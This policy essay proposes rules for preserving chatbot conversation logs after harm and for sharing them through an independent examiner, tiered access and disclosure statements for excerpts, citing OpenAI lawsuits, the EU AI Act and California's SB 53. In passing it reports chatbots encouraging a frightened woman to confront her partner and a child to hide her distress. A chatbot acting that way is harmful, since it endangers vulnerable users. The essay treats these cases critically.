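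People named in someone else's chats may not know that there is a record to request. In the April case, the woman who feared her ex-boyfriend also asked the court, in her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), to make OpenAI notify other potential victims identified in his chat logs, in certain circumstances. Someone in danger needs to know about the threat and should see the passage that contains it, but doesn't need to read what the user wrote about his health or his job. If the chat mentions an uninvolved friend or colleague, their name should be removed before anyone publishes it.

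Regulators can legally demand records but may still have to wait for them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner demanded documents from OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. A company is entitled to challenge an order it considers too broad, but the delay is a good reason to preserve the chats before such a dispute begins.

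Researchers need the histories of many users, including users who came to no harm, but they rarely need anyone's name. Their need for access is therefore the easiest to meet without embarrassing people, provided that users or their executors agree. Even without names, though, a long chat history can identify someone by a combination of job, town and illness.

The accused company needs the full record too, because it can't defend itself against an excerpt without the surrounding messages. But it shouldn't choose what the others see. In the copyright case in New York, OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations in the sample of 20 million that involved the plaintiffs' works, but the district judge upheld an order to produce the whole sample (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The news organizations also accuse OpenAI of concealing for two years that it had tools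 for searching ChatGPT's replies for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI contests their motion, but even if it is right, the other side can't know what a search missed when only the defendant can run it.

### What companies must report

A regulator might learn about a case from the company itself. Article 73 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, require reports of serious AI incidents.

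| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of the most powerful models |
| To whom | The national authority where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What they report | Incidents that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", such as a developer losing control of a model and someone dying or getting hurt as a result |
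| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Contents | The article has no list | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
| Are transcripts required? | No, but authorities can ask for logs | No |

Neither law was written for deaths like Adam Raine's. Article 73, like the Act's logging rules, doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. SB 53 covers powerful general models, but its four kinds of incident don't include a user's suicide after a conversation. One of the four is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooting fell below that threshold.

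Article 55 of the EU Act comes closer. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for a description of the outputs that led to the incident and, if known, the inputs behind them. But the company writes that description, which can be accurate and still omit the details needed to judge harm. For example, "the model gave relationship advice" would accurately describe a chatbot encouraging a frightened woman to confront her partner.

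Article 73 has one rule worth copying. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the AI system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a chatbot, this would mean not changing the system prompt or the model, or at least keeping copies of the originals, until someone outside the company knows about the incident.

A company's first report to the regulator should give the dates, the model version, the number of messages, confirmation that the record is being preserved, and a hash of the record. Requiring transcripts in every report would leave the regulator with an archive of people's worst moments, and many of the cases would turn out to have nothing to do with the chatbot. The regulator could instead request the transcripts it needs and use the hash to check whether the company had altered them since the first report.

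### What investigators hear in a cockpit recording

Aviation law compromises between secrecy and publication. After a serious accident, the National Transportation Safety Board takes the cockpit voice recorder to its own laboratory. A small group, usually including people from the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union as well as the Board's staff, listens to the recording and writes a transcript. Federal law forbids the Board to release the audio. The Board publishes only the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident, when it holds a public hearing or releases most of its other factual reports.

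The law also protects the recording in lawsuits. Before letting a party hear it, a judge must review it in private and find that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The party must then keep the recording confidential.

This approach suits chat logs. People can investigate frankly when private remarks won't be broadcast on the news. The published transcript also marks its gaps. Its key typically includes a symbol for a word that nobody could make out and another for a word that the group left out as irrelevant. By contrast, a newspaper that prints messages 40 and 47 of a chat rarely marks the six it skipped between them.

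One part of the compromise doesn't carry over to typed chats. The Board withholds the sound and publishes the words, which spares families the voices of dying pilots while giving the public most of the information. A typed chat has no sound to withhold, so the only way to protect a user is to publish fewer words.

Relevance is also harder to judge in a chat history than in a cockpit recording. The relevant parts of a cockpit recording usually relate to a flight of a few hours, and investigators can compare them with data from the aircraft. With a chat history, the parties may disagree about whether a conversation from eight months earlier has anything to do with the death. Whoever selects the relevant parts needs to hear from both sides first.

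The biggest difference is who controls the record. An airline may be a future defendant, but once the Board has the recorder, the airline can't edit the recording or decide who hears it. A chatbot company keeps the system record on its own servers, and no outside body collects it. The aviation model would therefore work for chatbots only if an outside body received a complete copy early, along with the hash.

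The Board also keeps victims' lawyers out of its investigation. Copying that rule would be a mistake. A company's engineers can explain what a memory note does, but the user's sister may be the only person who knows that "the lake house" was the family's name for a hospital. If the company is allowed to help interpret the chats, the user or someone who knew them should be too.

### A proposal for tiers of access

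No safety board for chatbots exists, but a court or regulator could appoint an independent examiner. American federal courts already appoint special masters to handle large or sensitive collections of evidence. In the proposal, the company would copy the complete record to the examiner within two weeks of a hold that leads to a lawsuit or an official inquiry. The rest of the access would look like this:

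| Who | What they may read | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner | Everything, including the system record | No financial tie to either side, and a log of every file opened |
| Lawyers and experts on both sides | The disputed conversations, anything they refer to, and other parts that either side shows are relevant, with the matching system record | The same copy for both sides, under a confidentiality order |
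| The user, or an executor after death | The user's messages, the replies, and the memory notes and safety flags about the user | Proof of identity, and any instructions the user left |
| A regulator | The first report, then the transcripts and logs it asks for | The same confidentiality as the examiner |
| A person whom the user threatened | A warning and the passages about them | Nothing about the user's other affairs |
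| Researchers | De-identified histories | Consent, ethical approval, and no copies outside a secure system |
| The public | Relevant passages | A disclosure statement, no instructions for causing harm, and no names of uninvolved living people |

The tiers would add to what people can already see. A user could still show her own screenshots to a reporter, and a court could still order more disclosure. The jury, not the examiner, would still decide whether the chatbot caused the harm.

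The examiner would have to read the disputed conversations closely and use searches or an AI judge on the rest, because reading everything would take too long. The 19 people in the study of delusional spirals by Moore and others averaged about 20,600 messages each. At roughly 170 words per message and 250 words a minute, reading one history would take about 230 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. Both sides should be able to suggest search terms and should learn how many messages each search found. The company would pay for the examination, since otherwise a family's access to the evidence would depend on its savings. A court could still order a family that brought a baseless claim to repay some of the cost.

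The strongest objection to an examiner is that another official might add months to lawsuits in which some families have already waited years. So a family should immediately receive the conversations it can already identify. Only the rest would need the examiner's approval, because they carry more risk of needlessly exposing something private.

### A statement to accompany an excerpt

Most people will see only an excerpt, so publishers should disclose how partial it is. They should give the total number of messages and the dates, for both the conversation and the account. They should also state what the excerpt leaves out, who chose it, and whether anyone changed the wording or order. Finally, they should identify the model and the memory settings, as far as they know them, and who holds the full record.

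Take the invented woman who planned to tell her partner Mark that she was moving out. Suppose she told him that night and he injured her. With her permission, her sister gives a newspaper three messages: the question about whether to do it tonight, the reply "Yes, do it tonight," and her answer that she would tell him when he got back from the pub. The newspaper reads the whole conversation and prints the three messages with this note:

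> This excerpt contains messages 211–213 of a 214-message conversation from 9–13 October, in their original wording and order. The user's account has 1,920 messages since March, and she knows of no other account. Her sister chose the excerpt. The newspaper read this conversation but not the others. The excerpt omits message 171, in which the user wrote that her partner scared her when he had been drinking, and message 214, the chatbot's answer to her plan. Memory was on, but the exact model version and the memory notes it received are unknown. The user's lawyer has an export. The company has the system record and has not answered the newspaper's request for it.

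The note is 108 words long, short enough to fit under a news story. Writing it would also help the editor, because anyone who writes "213 of 214" will notice that the excerpt stops one message before the end. A good editor would print that message too.

Companies that publish counts should give the same information and define what they counted. For its 1,800 refusals, OpenAI would state the period and the accounts it searched, how many requests called for a refusal, and how often a refused request succeeded after rewording. The plaintiffs would do the same for any count of harmful replies. In the Raine case, the parties could have published such a note while the transcripts stayed sealed, because it doesn't need to quote them.

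A statement can also mislead. A company could overwhelm readers with accurate figures, or a lawyer could write "routine conversation omitted" when the omitted part was a warning. Keeping the full record with an examiner, or at least depositing its hash, lets someone check the statement later.

### Victims who have only screenshots

Requiring context could exclude the people it should help. Someone who has left a violent partner may have three screenshots and no access to the account. A mother may have photographed her daughter's screen before the phone locked permanently. If editors refused every excerpt that lacked a complete statement of its context, these people could not publish their evidence, while the company that has the servers could still publish its version.

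"Unknown" should therefore be an acceptable answer to every item. The mother's note could say, "Three screenshots from my daughter's phone, taken in May. I don't know how long the conversation was." A reader would learn how little is available and could still take the messages seriously. A screenshot of a chatbot encouraging a child to hide her distress is a good reason to investigate, even though it can't show how often that happened or what it led to.

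The disclosure statement should be optional for private people. Companies, lawyers who speak to the press and established news organizations have more resources, so they should complete it as far as they can. The standard works better as a professional norm than as a law, because legally requiring people to attach a form before describing their own conversations would probably conflict with free speech protections in the United States.

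If the user or executor asks for the message count, dates, model version and memory settings missing from an excerpt, the company should provide them free of charge within two weeks. Until it does, it shouldn't criticize the excerpt for lacking information that only the company has.

Victims may be more afraid of what the company could publish in reply. A woman who shares three messages about Mark might worry that the company will answer with forty about her drinking or her marriage. She should be able to publish an excerpt and keep everything else she wrote private. If the company thinks the excerpt is misleading, it could ask her to release particular messages or ask an examiner to confirm that they change the meaning. It could then say publicly that the excerpt omits something important, without quoting the omitted messages.

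Publishing partial evidence can also help make the rest public. Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, published its excerpts from the Tumbler Ridge chats before the court had released any, so readers couldn't check them against the logs. But the coverage was one of Corley's reasons for refusing to seal the chats as a whole.
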